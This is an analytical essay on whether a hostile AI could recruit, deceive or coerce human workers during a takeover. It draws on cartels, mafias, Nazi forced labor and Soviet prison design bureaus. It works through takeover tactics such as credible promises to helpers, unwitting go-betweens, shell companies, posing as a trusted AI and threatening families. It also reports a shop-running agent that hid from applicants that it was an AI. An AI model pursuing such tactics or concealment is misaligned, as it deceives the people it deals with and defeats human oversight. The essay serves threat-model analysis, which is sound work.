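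The pessimist can answer that the killers had already got most of the labor they wanted. At Treblinka they murdered about 865,000 people in 18 months, and the last mass killings came only a few weeks after the revolt. At Belzec, where they murdered nearly 450,000, the workers never revolted, and the killers got the last of them onto a train by giving them food for the journey and falsely telling them they were going to Germany. Historians also know much less about camps without revolts, because so few people survived them. The three revolts therefore do not show that prisoners in this position usually rebel.

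Workers are likely to become most suspicious once the AI hardly needs them. If robots already do nine-tenths of the work when people walk out, the AI loses only a tenth of its labor. For the optimist to be right, people would have to leave much earlier.

Free people might do so, because a technician who goes home every evening does not have to wait until the last month to escape. Around the Łódź ghetto, by contrast, the Germans put police posts every 50 to 100 meters and shot about 180 people for coming too close to the fence, according to the Warsaw Ghetto Museum's *‘The Streets appeared to have died out’*. Having somewhere to go also mattered in the camps. When some Polish Jews from a Sobibor forest work team tried to run in July 1943, the Dutch Jews in the team stayed, because they doubted they could survive in Poland without knowing the language.

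An AI might struggle to hold millions of people captive. The guards at the Nazi camps were Germans and Ukrainians whom the Nazis had no plan to exterminate. An AI hostile to all of humanity would have no such people to hire, so it would need armed machines or human guards who had the same reasons as everyone else to distrust it.

However, guards do not have to be safe themselves. In Łódź, the Germans made the ghetto's Jewish police, who were captives too, help with the roundups. A guard who believes the AI will kill guards last may still do the job.

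### How an AI might get people to believe it

The simplest way around a commitment problem is to pay in advance, because workers who already have the money don't have to trust their employer to pay it later. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AIs give their human helpers valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money. Advance payment works for wages but not for a promise to let the helpers survive, which the AI can keep only after it has won.

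Karnofsky calls the AIs' promise of better treatment in his example "genuine", but that helps only if recruits can tell a sincere AI from a lying one. A good record would not prove much, because an AI that planned to eventually kill its helpers would still have every reason to pay them on time and treat them well until then.

Still, keeping the promise might cost an AI very little. Spending $50,000 a year on each of 100,000 helpers would total $5 billion, less than 0.005% of what the world economy produces today. The low cost does not by itself make the promise believable, because an AI that saw no benefit in keeping people alive would save even that. But almost any small reason to keep the promise could be enough. The AI might want some people around in case its robots failed, or it might put a little value on keeping its word. It might also expect to meet other AIs someday and want to be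 able to show them that it honors its deals.

The SS regarded the Sonderkommando prisoners as bearers of secrets, so their work gave it an extra reason to kill them. Russia's handlers have killed recruits for similar reasons, according to Ukraine's security service. An AI still fighting governments might also kill helpers who knew too much, but it would no longer have that reason once it had won and had nobody left to hide from.

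#### Giving people a way to punish it

An AI could make a promise more credible by giving up some of its power to break it. In Fearon's model, a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. An AI might leave people in control of a chemical or machine part that it could not make itself, or let them build a device that would destroy its data centers if the AI betrayed them.

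The workers would have to be sure that the device worked and that the AI could not secretly disable it, which would be hard if the AI were much better at engineering than they are, as it may be. The AI would also be delaying its own self-sufficiency, so it would probably agree only if it badly needed the labor.

The same difficulty comes up in a wider dispute about whether an AI with goals unlike ours would fight humanity or bargain with it. The case for bargaining begins with Fearon's observation that both sides lose something in a war, so there should be some settlement they would both prefer. A skeptic can accept this and still expect the settlement to be terrible for humanity, which could not get more out of the AI than the AI would lose by fighting and winning. If an engineered disease could kill nearly everyone, the AI might lose far less by using it than by leaving people the land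 and energy they need. Farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land. The AI would also keep getting stronger, so each year it would lose less by breaking the agreement.

The AI would have to concede much less in deals with individual workers than in a deal with humanity. While it still needs human labor, the threat to withhold that labor is one of people's best sources of bargaining power. If the AI can hire workers one at a time, each for a salary and a promise of safety, it does not have to make the concessions that humanity would demand collectively.

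#### Not knowing when the end will come

People can reason back from the last year only if they know roughly when it will come. An AI would have good reason to prolong the uncertainty that Cotra expects. It could build robots at scattered sites, keep people in jobs that machines could already do, and announce false delays. As long as workers thought the AI would need them next year, their reason to trust it would be about as strong as a cartel driver's reason to trust the cartel.

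The prisoners at Treblinka and Sobibor noticed the end coming because they could see the trains and the work in front of them. Some of an AI's workers might see similar signs. The people assembling repair robots would know how many had left the factory, and power station operators would see the machines arrive. But somebody polishing lenses for a chip-making machine might have no idea how close the AI was to doing without lens polishers.

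Uncertainty could also make people leave while the AI still needed them. The rumor that frightened the prisoners at Sobibor was at least partly false. Workers who knew the AI would eventually kill them, but not when, might treat every new robot as a sign that the time had come. To keep them working, the AI would have to keep reassuring them, and they would know that it would say the same things on the day it killed them.

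#### Settling for a small chance

Few people would need to trust the AI completely. In the earlier model of a worker's choice, about a 1% chance of being spared was enough to outweigh a $50,000 penalty. It is hard to be 99% sure that an AI would break a promise it could keep with almost no sacrifice.

But the protection premium is what matters, and it could even be negative. An AI that cared so little about people that it left a few million alive by accident might spare farmers in remote valleys more often than technicians living next to its data centers. Someone who believed this would expect to be safer moving to a valley. And a person who gave the AI's promise a 1% chance of being true might ignore it, since many people treat such small odds as zero.

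Others do the opposite, as the gang's foot soldiers did when they risked their lives for a slim chance of running it. An AI looking for helpers would want people like that and could offer them a much larger prize. It would find them more easily for work that needs little training than for jobs in a chip factory.

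## Family ties, go-betweens and workers who do not know their employer

Criminal groups often recruit through their members' relatives and friends. An AI has no relatives, so an optimist can argue that it would lack one of the main ways violent employers find and keep workers. How much this would hinder the AI depends on what relatives do for a criminal group and whether an AI could get the same help elsewhere.

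### What relatives do for a criminal group

The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, relies on kinship more than most mafias. A blood family forms the core of each basic unit, and families seal alliances through their children's marriages. In *Mafia Brotherhoods* (2003), the criminologist Letizia Paoli compared it with Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, where blood ties matter less but a ritual still makes new members brothers of the rest.

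A boss with four sons has four likely recruits who grew up around the business, so he doesn't need to advertise. People who already know each other can also keep out the police. When Italian police arrested the Sicilian boss Salvatore Lo Piccolo in 2007, they found a typed list of rules. One forbade members to introduce themselves to each other without a third person present, and another barred anyone with a close relative in the police from joining.

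Family ties also make it harder to leave. A member of the 'Ndrangheta who testifies may have to help send his father or brother to prison, and for decades far fewer members of the 'Ndrangheta testified than members of Cosa Nostra. Cosa Nostra sometimes took relatives hostage. In 1993 its men kidnapped the 12-year-old son of Santino Di Matteo, who was telling prosecutors about the murder of the judge Giovanni Falcone. Di Matteo did not withdraw his testimony, and in 1996 they killed the boy.

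Authorities in the Mexican state of Jalisco say that organized crime now finds recruits through their relatives, friends and acquaintances as well as social media, according to El Financiero's *Crimen organizado diversifica sus tácticas* (2026). Virginia Ponce of the search group Manos Buscadoras warned that recruiters were taking children between 13 and 16. El Imparcial's *Jóvenes de solo 13 años son reclutados por el crimen organizado* (2026) reports that the state's security ministry found many young recruits had listened to friends who had already gone and returned, and who urged them to "go and come back".

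These warnings come from officials and campaigners, who give no counts. Recruiters also reach many strangers. Mexico's national intelligence center has found about 1,800 web pages linked to the criminal recruitment of young people, according to *Crimen organizado recluta a menores entre amigos, familiares y falsas ofertas* (Toribio, 2026). Recruiters can start by offering protection and a sense of belonging as well as money, and such an offer is probably more convincing from a friend or cousin than from a web page.

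### What an AI without relatives would lose

A teenager who has worked for a cartel and come home helps it recruit his friends, because they can see that he is alive. A hostile AI would have nobody like this at first, but it would as soon as it had paid somebody and let them go home. That person could truthfully tell others that the AI pays on time, but would not know what it would do once it no longer needed anyone.

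The AI would also have no family ties to its workers, so a worker who reported it to the police would not be betraying a father or brother. Criminals without family ties have a partial substitute, which the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009). They build trust by letting partners learn compromising things about them, so that each could ruin the other. An AI might know many compromising things about a worker, but the worker would have little to hold over an AI that everyone already knew to be hostile. The AI could therefore blackmail workers, but they would gain no reason to trust it.

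Having no kin would be an advantage for an AI in recruiting, because it could approach anyone with a phone. A group that recruits mainly from a few families can't grow much faster than those families do. Paoli argues that such narrow recruitment also leaves the Italian mafias short of people with professional skills.

#### Whether families would pull workers out

The family of an 'Ndrangheta member often shares in his money and standing, but an AI that meant to kill everyone would be planning to kill its workers' families too, so optimists can expect parents and spouses to beg workers to quit.

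In 2012 a juvenile court in Reggio Calabria, under the judge Roberto Di Bella, began moving children out of 'Ndrangheta families to keep them from following their fathers into crime. Some mothers later asked the court to take their sons away. If women who had lived among the 'Ndrangheta for years would do that, the family of a power station operator who had worked for an AI for a month might be more willing to seek outside help to get the operator away from it.

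But the mothers were trying to save their own sons from prison or an early death, and a son who left was safer. An operator who quit would hardly change the AI's chance of winning, so the family would be in almost as much danger as before and would have lost a wage. Relatives would have a stronger reason to press for quitting if the police were arresting the AI's workers or neighbors were attacking them. So family pressure would mostly add to the effect of those punishments. Shame could also matter, especially in a small town where everyone knew who worked at the plant.

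Love for one's family could also push a person to work for the AI. In the earlier model of a worker's choice, about a 1% chance of being spared was enough to outweigh a $50,000 penalty. If the worker values the lives of five relatives as highly as their own, and the AI promises to spare all six, a chance of about one in 600 is enough. Many parents who would refuse to save only themselves might accept a small chance of saving their children.

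The AI could also threaten families. This could work even on people who were sure that it would eventually kill everyone, because they would still want their children to live through this year. But people would believe the threat only if the AI had some way to carry it out. A cartel has gunmen who live in the same town as the worker's children. Early in a conflict, an AI without armed machines nearby would first have to recruit gunmen, and it could not recruit the first of them by threatening their families.

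A threat also loses its force once the employer has carried it out. Cosa Nostra's internal war of the early 1980s killed many relatives of Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso, and two of his sons disappeared. In 1984 Buscetta began talking to Falcone.

### Human go-betweens

An AI has no relatives, but it could work through people who have them. If it persuaded one person who ran a security company or a building firm, that person could hire in the ordinary way, through friends, family and a good local reputation. The AI would not need to win over each recruit's relatives itself.

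People already take orders from software that acts on behalf of a human owner. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, expects more of these arrangements, such as startup founders who direct AIs that direct employees. Kaufman recently published an app by following an AI's instructions, such as which button to click on a web page. The work was fairly mindless, and Kaufman only loosely checked whether any of it was foolish. As AIs improve, Kaufman expects people to stop doing even that. If so, employees who carry out an AI's instructions will become less used to asking what they are for.

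Kaufman's founder is in charge of the AIs. In a business that served a hostile AI, the founder would take orders from it, but the employees could have the same contract, boss and instructions in their earpieces.

A go-between who knew the truth would be a serious weakness for the AI. Buscetta's testimony helped convict more than 300 people. A government could offer go-betweens money, immunity and protection for their families, and unlike the AI, it would have a long future to keep its word. A cartel has the same problem with its managers, but it can rely partly on their loyalty to relatives inside the organization.

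So the AI would probably prefer go-betweens who did not know who they worked for. They could not inform on it until they found out. They would also recruit more convincingly, since they would believe what they told people.

### People who are attached to an AI

Some people might help a hostile AI because they were fond of it, even if they did not share or understand its goals. Someone who had confided in an AI every day for ten years might treat an order to shut it down as a threat to a friend. If the AI asked such people for help, a few might agree even after learning that it meant to kill others, and perhaps them too. This is conjecture, because no one has observed people who loved an AI and knew it was hostile to humanity.

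People do become attached to AI systems. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, found in a 2025 survey that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. About a third of those users found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

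Few of these people would commit crimes for a chatbot, but at least one man has planned a murder with a chatbot's encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Chail was seriously mentally ill and the plan was his own, so the case doesn't show that an AI can turn a contented person into an accomplice.

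If, at a guess, one in a thousand of OpenAI's 1.2 million attached users were willing to help, that would be 1,200 people, slightly more than the workforce in Cotra's earpiece scenario. But they would be scattered around the world, and hardly any would work in a chip factory. Attached users would be more useful to an AI as go-betweens, or as defenders who publicly disputed the accusations against it.

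People also become attached to a particular AI. Someone who loves one company's chatbot has no obvious reason to help a different system, and might want to protect their chatbot from it.

### Knowing that an AI is hostile and knowing whom one works for

The optimist's argument starts from revealed hostility, but "revealed" could mean either that the public knows some AI is hostile or that a worker knows a particular job serves it. People can't refuse to work for the AI unless they know which jobs serve it, and a public warning that it is hostile doesn't give them that knowledge.

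A young man in Jalisco who takes a cartel's money generally knows what a cartel is and who is paying him. The cartel may trick him with a false job advertisement, but he learns the truth when armed men take his phone. Someone who makes pumps for a company that secretly serves an AI might never find out.

The company could look normal. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned some forty years ago that a company could one day lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Dan-Cohen was thinking about what a corporation is in law, but a hostile AI could use such a company to hire people who would never knowingly work for it.

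#### How little a warning might change

Even a worker who took the warnings seriously might keep working. Suppose a technician thinks there is an 80% chance the warnings are true and that, if they are, one job in a thousand like theirs serves the hostile AI. The technician should then put the chance that their own job serves it at 0.08%. If the penalty for helping the AI is $50,000, as before, the expected loss is only $40, against a wage of $20,000. The technician would have to be more than 40% sure that the job served the AI before the expected penalty outweighed the wage.

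Concern for other people shrinks in the same way. The earlier worker, who valued each stranger's life at $3, expected to do $24,000 of harm by helping the AI. At 0.08%, the expected harm is about $19.

A small suspicion would matter much more to someone who could easily work elsewhere. If the technician could move to a company they trusted for $500 a year less, a suspicion of slightly more than 1% would be enough to make them leave. Firms that could prove who controlled them would then find it easier to hire, and firms that couldn't might have to pay more. This would help the optimist's case if plenty of trustworthy employers needed technicians during the crisis.

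Governments could raise the penalty for helping a hostile AI, but if they punished only people who helped it knowingly, workers would have a reason not to ask who they were working for. Punishing people who did not know would be unfair and might frighten workers away from honest companies that used AI.

#### Doubting the warning, or blaming another AI

An official announcement that an AI was hostile would not convince everyone. Many people doubted that COVID-19 was dangerous even while the hospitals near them were full, and a hostile AI might not have done anything so visible yet. The AI could also deny the charge and might argue better than its accusers. People attached to it would be especially likely to believe the denial.

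Others would accept the warning but assume it was about a different AI. By then, most workplaces would probably be using several AI systems from different companies, with many copies of each. An engineer might believe the warning and still trust the system that schedules repairs at the plant, because it has behaved well for years. The government might not know which copies were dangerous either.

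A worker could even think they were fighting the hostile AI. If governments used trusted AI systems for defense, those systems would need chips and electricity, and a patriotic technician might work extra shifts to supply them. A hostile AI that passed for one of the trusted systems would get that labor, and a stronger attachment to humanity would only make the deceived workers try harder. Russian handlers have already used loyalty this way by posing as Ukrainian security officers.

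### Workers whom AI agents have already hired

AI agents have recently begun to hire people for physical tasks, mostly in experiments and on small marketplaces. None of these agents has declared itself hostile to humanity, but the cases give some idea of how much workers learn about who is hiring them and how much they care.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, set up the best-documented cases. In 2025 it and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, but everyone there knew it was an AI. Andon Labs' next shop hired from the general public. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit.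 Luna chose the stock, commissioned a muralist and advertised for staff on the jobs site Indeed. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some work after a single call of five to 15 minutes.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that saying so at the start of a job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". No one had told it to deceive people for a hostile purpose, and its aim was apparently just to fill the jobs. An AI with an ordinary business goal can therefore recruit workers without them knowing that it is an AI.

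Luna may have been wrong about the applicants. Some computer science students applied out of curiosity, and Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience. The many people who apply for jobs on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, don't seem to mind working for one either, though people who sign up to such a site are presumably more relaxed about it than most.

Workers who have talked to reporters sound more amused than frightened. "It's the easiest job I've ever had," one of the San Francisco staff told Pirate Wires, calling the manager "a damn near non-entity." In Stockholm, Andon Labs runs a café where an AI called Mona hires the staff and orders the supplies, as Euronews (2026) reports. A barista there, Kajetan Grzelczak, put up a "wall of shame" of Mona's ordering mistakes, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

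The San Francisco staff had good reason to relax, because Andon Labs itself employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections (Fortune, 2026). When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The staff were trusting a human company that had put an AI in charge of a shop, so their good humor is weak evidence of how people would treat an AI that no person or company was responsible for.

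#### Errands for unknown clients

RentAHuman offers less protection and less information. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that paid €9 for somebody to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did it even though the listing gave no reason.

The same article describes Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who used the site to pay someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The sign was misleading, since Weiler had thought of the job and offered the money himself. The joke was harmless, but passersby could not have known that a person was behind it, and a worker on the site can easily make the opposite mistake of thinking a person hired them when an AI did.

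RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings, and that clients identify themselves as human or agent. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled "human" and 72 had a label naming an agent or bot. The labels come from users or the platform and cannot show who designed, supervised or benefited from a task. 241 of the listings asked workers to prove their identity, so a worker could easily show identification to a client whose own label nobody outside the platform can check.

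An AI client's behaviour may put people off more than the fact that it is an AI. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work through RentAHuman for $5 an hour, but no AI agents contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which gave him "the ick", according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

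Rogers's trouble finding work fits the site's numbers. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, while YeckehZaare's searches in May returned 980 listings on the site, many of which clients had already cancelled. Many of the profiles are probably idle, but people offering to do errands for unknown clients still seem to far outnumber the clients who want them.

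That supply might shrink sharply after a public alarm. A person who would walk in circles for an unknown client today might hesitate once the news was full of reports of an AI trying to kill everyone, though others would need the €9 more than ever.

### Checking who is behind a job

Optimists can answer that workers would not have to find out alone who they were working for. After an alarm, employers would question unusual orders, banks would check their customers more closely, and governments would demand to know who controlled each company that bought chips or large amounts of electricity.

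No legal system recognizes an AI as a person, as JURIST points out, so a person or company normally has to sign the lease, open the bank account and employ the staff. Luna could run a shop only because Andon Labs did these things. Investigators would therefore have somebody to question, who might be frightened, cheated or simply willing to talk.

Today's checks have gaps. Banks in most countries must find out who owns a company before opening an account for it, but in March 2025 the US Treasury dropped a requirement for American companies to report their real owners to the government. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that filters for dangerous tasks on marketplaces like RentAHuman would also have to detect when several harmless-looking steps add up to something harmful, and it treats workers' informed consent to AI clients as a question for research.

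For small jobs, even a good check would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one company in 10,000 serves the hostile AI, and a check catches 90% of such companies but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 companies, it would flag about 100 honest ones and probably the one that serves the AI. Investigators could work through that list, but among millions of companies they would have to clear tens of thousands of honest businesses, many of them unable to pay staff while their accounts were frozen. Governments would be under pressure to loosen the check.

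An AI would probably find it far harder to hide a large industrial project, such as a new chip factory, from the thousands of people building it than to hide who had ordered a parcel delivery. An advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion, takes years to build and depends on machines that only a few companies can make. There are few enough of these factories for inspectors to visit each one and interview its managers.

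However, the AI might not need a new chip factory. An existing one sells to many customers, and the people who run it cannot see where each chip ends up. Smugglers have got advanced chips into China despite American export controls, so tracing the chips is harder than finding the factory. Large numbers of chips need large data centers, which inspectors could find from their electricity use, but these too may have thousands of legitimate customers.

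Checks on ownership would help least if the hostile AI were already running inside a well-known AI company, as in the takeover route Steckler discusses. The company would have real owners, a real address and a clean banking record. Its technicians would be right about who employed them, and inspectors would confirm it. To learn that the work served a hostile AI, someone would have to find out what the company's systems were doing, and the government might be relying on those same systems to help investigate.

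## The number and skill of the workers an AI would need

Cartels mostly need lookouts, smugglers and gunmen, and the Jalisco cartel can train a gunman in about a month. A hostile AI would need people to run mines, power grids, chip factories and the rest of an industrial economy. Many of those jobs take years to learn, so an employer that could easily find gunmen might still fail to find enough technicians. How much this helps the optimist depends on how many people the AI would need and whether it could force skilled people to work well.

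### A thousand people or tens of millions

Lee objected that Cotra's earpiece scenario would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand. Cotra explained that she was picturing millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing only the little that was left, like the worker who picks things up and puts them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee did not believe that thousands of people would be enough even with that many robots.

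Lee's main reason is that the work is spread all over the world. In his exchange with Cotra, he gave the examples of climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be there for the other 1%. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. Lee did not know whether the AI would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of workers in total.

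He also pointed out that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could use bad robots instead, and keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. This suggests that the number of people an AI needs could stay in the millions until robots were fairly good and then fall quickly to zero. The period that worries Cotra, when a few coerced people or defectors would be enough, might then be very short.

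Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee accepts this, but they disagree about how fast the number will fall. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs, hire people for the rest and then expand production, which can offset the reduction in workers. A mine with 1,000 workers that automates 99% of the work needs only ten, but it would need 1,000 again to supply an AI with a hundred times as much ore.

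But an AI in the middle of a conflict might not want to expand. Lee's figure is for a whole society in which an AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. Keeping some data centers running for two years is a much smaller job. Chips can last several years, so the AI could do without chip factories for a while, but it would need electricity and cooling every day. In a short conflict, the most important workers would be those who ran the power grid, and they would number far fewer than tens of millions.

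### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a certain problem on one particular machine. This tacit knowledge comes from experience and is hard to put into words. An AI that lost these people could not replace them by instructing newcomers through earpieces, because it would not know what to tell them.

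Cotra has two answers. Companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on this work, so the AI may already have the knowledge before any conflict starts. Or AI systems may become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first answer is more convincing for chip factories than for their suppliers. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, noted that chip production depends on thousands of components from industries where automation may be less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those industries. Lee also doubts that chip factories have much routine work left to automate. He thinks they need people mainly when a machine goes wrong, which is when undocumented know-how matters most.

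Trial and error could work, but it might be slow. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, and an AI could not shorten that time by thinking faster. Inspections along the way catch many faults, but some don't show up until the end. An AI with a large stock of chips could survive a bad year of production, but one that was losing equipment to air strikes might not.

### Whether force works on skilled people

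An AI could try to keep the experts at work by threatening them. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, used a distinction between effort and care to explain where masters relied on slaves and how they treated them. All work needs some of both, but carrying rocks mostly takes effort, while tending vines takes a lot of care. Fear of pain can make people work harder, but it also makes them anxious and therefore careless. Threats are therefore better suited to work that mostly needs effort, and rewards to work that needs a lot of care.

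At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Fenoaltea also estimated that each slave on a plantation in the American South in 1860 worked with only about $200 worth of property that a careless or angry worker could easily damage. That was roughly a quarter of the price of an average slave. A single machine for printing the finest patterns on chips costs around $200 million, so relying on frightened workers in a chip factory would be very risky.

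Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom*, a study of ancient Rome, offers a rival explanation. Threats cost a master less than rewards because he doesn't have to carry them out if the slave obeys. But if the work is complex, the master often can't tell whether a slave tried, so he will punish some who did, injuring slaves he has paid a lot to buy or train. Roman masters therefore tended to use physical punishment for simple tasks and rewards for complex ones, and some slaves who did complex work ended up free and rich.

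Both explanations fit the Roman evidence, but they imply different things for an AI. If masters could not judge complex work, an AI that watched every movement through a camera could use threats where a Roman could not. If fear itself makes people careless, constant watching would not help and might make things worse. Both explanations are probably partly true. Watching also helps only if the AI knows what good work looks like, and it may not when the know-how was never written down.

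#### What happens to a worker who refuses

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, coercion means making it worse to refuse a job. The employer chooses an amount of force *g*, which the economists call "guns", though it also covers things like confiscating identity documents. A worker who refuses gets the outside option *ū* minus *g*. One who accepts chooses an effort level *a*, which is also the chance that the work succeeds. This effort costs the worker *c*(*a*). The employer pays a wage *w* for success and inflicts a punishment *p* for failure, so the worker accepts if

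$$aw - (1-a)p - c(a) \geq \bar{u} - g$$

For a given level of effort, every extra dollar of threatened harm lets the employer pay a dollar less each time the work succeeds. A threat of $1,000 in harm saves $900 on average if the worker succeeds 90% of the time, but only $500 if the worker succeeds half the time. Force is therefore most profitable when the employer wants a lot of effort, because more effort makes success more likely.

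In the model, employers use less force on people with good alternatives. Good alternatives make a worker expensive, so the employer settles for less effort, and force then saves less money. In *The economics of child soldiering*, Blattman (2010) describes a similar theory of armed groups, which he developed with Bernd Beber. Able people know they have good options and run away if a group coerces them, so the group can only trick or threaten the less able into fighting. Skilled technicians usually have good options, so both theories give the optimist some support.

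However, an employer can be powerful enough to destroy those options. In the model, someone who escapes has a probability *γ* of ending up with another coercive employer, and otherwise earns a free worker's wage *ũ*. If every coercive employer uses the same amount of force *G*, the outside option is

$$\bar{u} = \tilde{u} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}G$$

Suppose the free wage is $50,000 and the harm workers suffer for refusing a coercive employer is equivalent to losing $10,000. If half of those who escape end up with another coercive employer, the outside option is worth $40,000. If four-fifths do, it is worth $10,000, and the harm for refusing the first employer reduces that to zero. An AI fighting governments that still controlled most of the world would be closer to the first case, while one that had already taken over would be closer to the second, because technicians would have nowhere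 better to go.

Coerced workers might still do the job badly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that they have a reason to avoid learning skills useful only to their current employer, because more productive workers face more coercion. They may even have a reason to sabotage equipment. The know-how Lee describes is largely useful only to one employer. A technician working under threat would gain little by figuring out why one machine keeps failing, and even less by telling the AI.

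### Technicians, armaments workers and imprisoned engineers

Mexico's cartels have needed some skilled workers. The Zetas cartel needed engineers and technicians to design, build and maintain its private radio network, and apparently got some of them by kidnapping, according to KCUR's *Mexico Busts Drug Cartels' Private Phone Networks* (2011). Vice's *Radio Silence* names missing engineers, including José Antonio Robledo Fernández, who disappeared in January 2009, and a man who worked for IBM. The Mexican news site Animal Político counted at least 36 engineers and technicians kidnapped between 2008 and 2012. Few if any came home, so nobody knows how many worked on the radios.

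The cartels seem to have paid for skilled labor too. The Arizona Daily Star reports that a man named del Toro, who set up a radio network for the Gulf cartel and the Zetas across most of Mexico's states, said in a plea agreement that he had employed specialists to run it and research new technology. Mexican officials described the cartels' radio systems as less unified than that. Either way, such networks are fairly simple and often use ordinary commercial equipment. A few dozen skilled people could do much of the work, whereas a chip factory needs thousands.

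#### German armaments

Nazi Germany forced far more skilled people to work. Spoerer (2010), in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, counts almost nine million foreign workers and camp prisoners near the end of the war: nearly six million foreign civilians, 2.2 million prisoners of war and about 700,000 people in concentration camps. A few of the civilians had come freely, but the total is still close to the low end of Lee's estimate.

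Germany first promised workers from occupied western Europe the same pay as Germans, but only a small percentage of industrial workers accepted. The occupiers then closed local businesses or withheld their supplies, which raised unemployment. They could also cut the food stamps of families whose members failed to register for work. In the terms of the coercion model, these measures made people's outside options worse. When they also failed to bring in enough workers, the occupiers turned to open force and conscripted or deported people. More than 600,000 French workers went to Germany under a compulsory scheme that began after Germany demanded more workers, especially skilled ones.

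At their peak in 1944, foreigners and prisoners of war made up a third of the German munitions industry's workers, according to research quoted by Anti-Dismal (2012), an economics blog. They were less productive than free Germans, but often not by much. In wartime reports from western Germany, collected by the historian Ulrich Herbert, many groups of foreign civilians produced 60 to 100% as much as German workers. Prisoners of war in the mines produced about half as much.

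German companies made forced labor more useful by using assembly lines, which split a complicated job into small ones, each with a few repeated hand movements. Hachtmann (2010), in *Fordism and Unfree Labour*, calls this a "technology of domination" as well as a way to produce more, and examines how German industry combined it with the labor of concentration camp prisoners. Someone who makes the same three movements all day needs little training, and a guard can easily see if they stop.

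The Mittelwerk is a harder case for Fenoaltea's theory. In this underground factory, concentration camp prisoners built V-2 rockets alongside German workers. Rockets need careful work, yet the prisoners lived in terror. About 20,000 of the 60,000 people sent to the camp complex died. The SS hanged roughly 200 for suspected sabotage, yet the factory produced more than 5,000 rockets. Many of the rockets failed, but the design was also immature, so nobody can say how much damage the prisoners did.

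The Mittelwerk shows that workers can be terrorized into building complicated machines. But Germany also had loyal engineers to plan the work, foremen to check it and an army that controlled the territory. An AI could do the engineering itself. It would have more difficulty controlling territory, and Germany's nine million forced workers are poor evidence of what an employer could do without that control.

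#### The Soviet prison design bureaus

Few jobs take more care than designing a bomber, yet the Soviet Union got prisoners to do it. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, worked in Moscow with other imprisoned engineers on what became the Tu-2 bomber. Vladimir Petlyakov led another team of prisoners, who designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s.

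These prisoners worked for rewards as well as from fear. They ate far better than people in ordinary labor camps, and success could bring freedom. The state released Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. If they refused to work, they risked going to a labor camp, so their outside option was terrible. The bureaus therefore fit both Dari-Mattiacci's account of rewards and the coercion model, and they are evidence that an employer can force experts to do good work.

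An AI could use food and threats to motivate workers, as the Soviet state did with its imprisoned engineers. But a worker who expected the AI to kill everyone in the end would not believe a promise of freedom. The Soviet engineers could also want their country to have good bombers, even if they hated the people who had locked them up. Their work was also easier to check, because a test flight shows whether a design works, while a technician's small act of carelessness in a chip factory may go unnoticed for weeks.

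### Applying the cartels' share to the whole world

By the estimate discussed earlier, the number of cartel members in Mexico is equal to about 0.29% of the number of employed people in the country. The same share of the world's labor force, which is about 3.7 billion people, would be about 10.8 million.

| Workers the AI needs | Share of the world's labor force | Compared with the cartels' share in Mexico |
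|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00003% | about one ten-thousandth |
| 10 million | 0.27% | slightly smaller |
| 50 million | 1.35% | 4.6 times as large |
| 100 million | 2.7% | 9.3 times as large |

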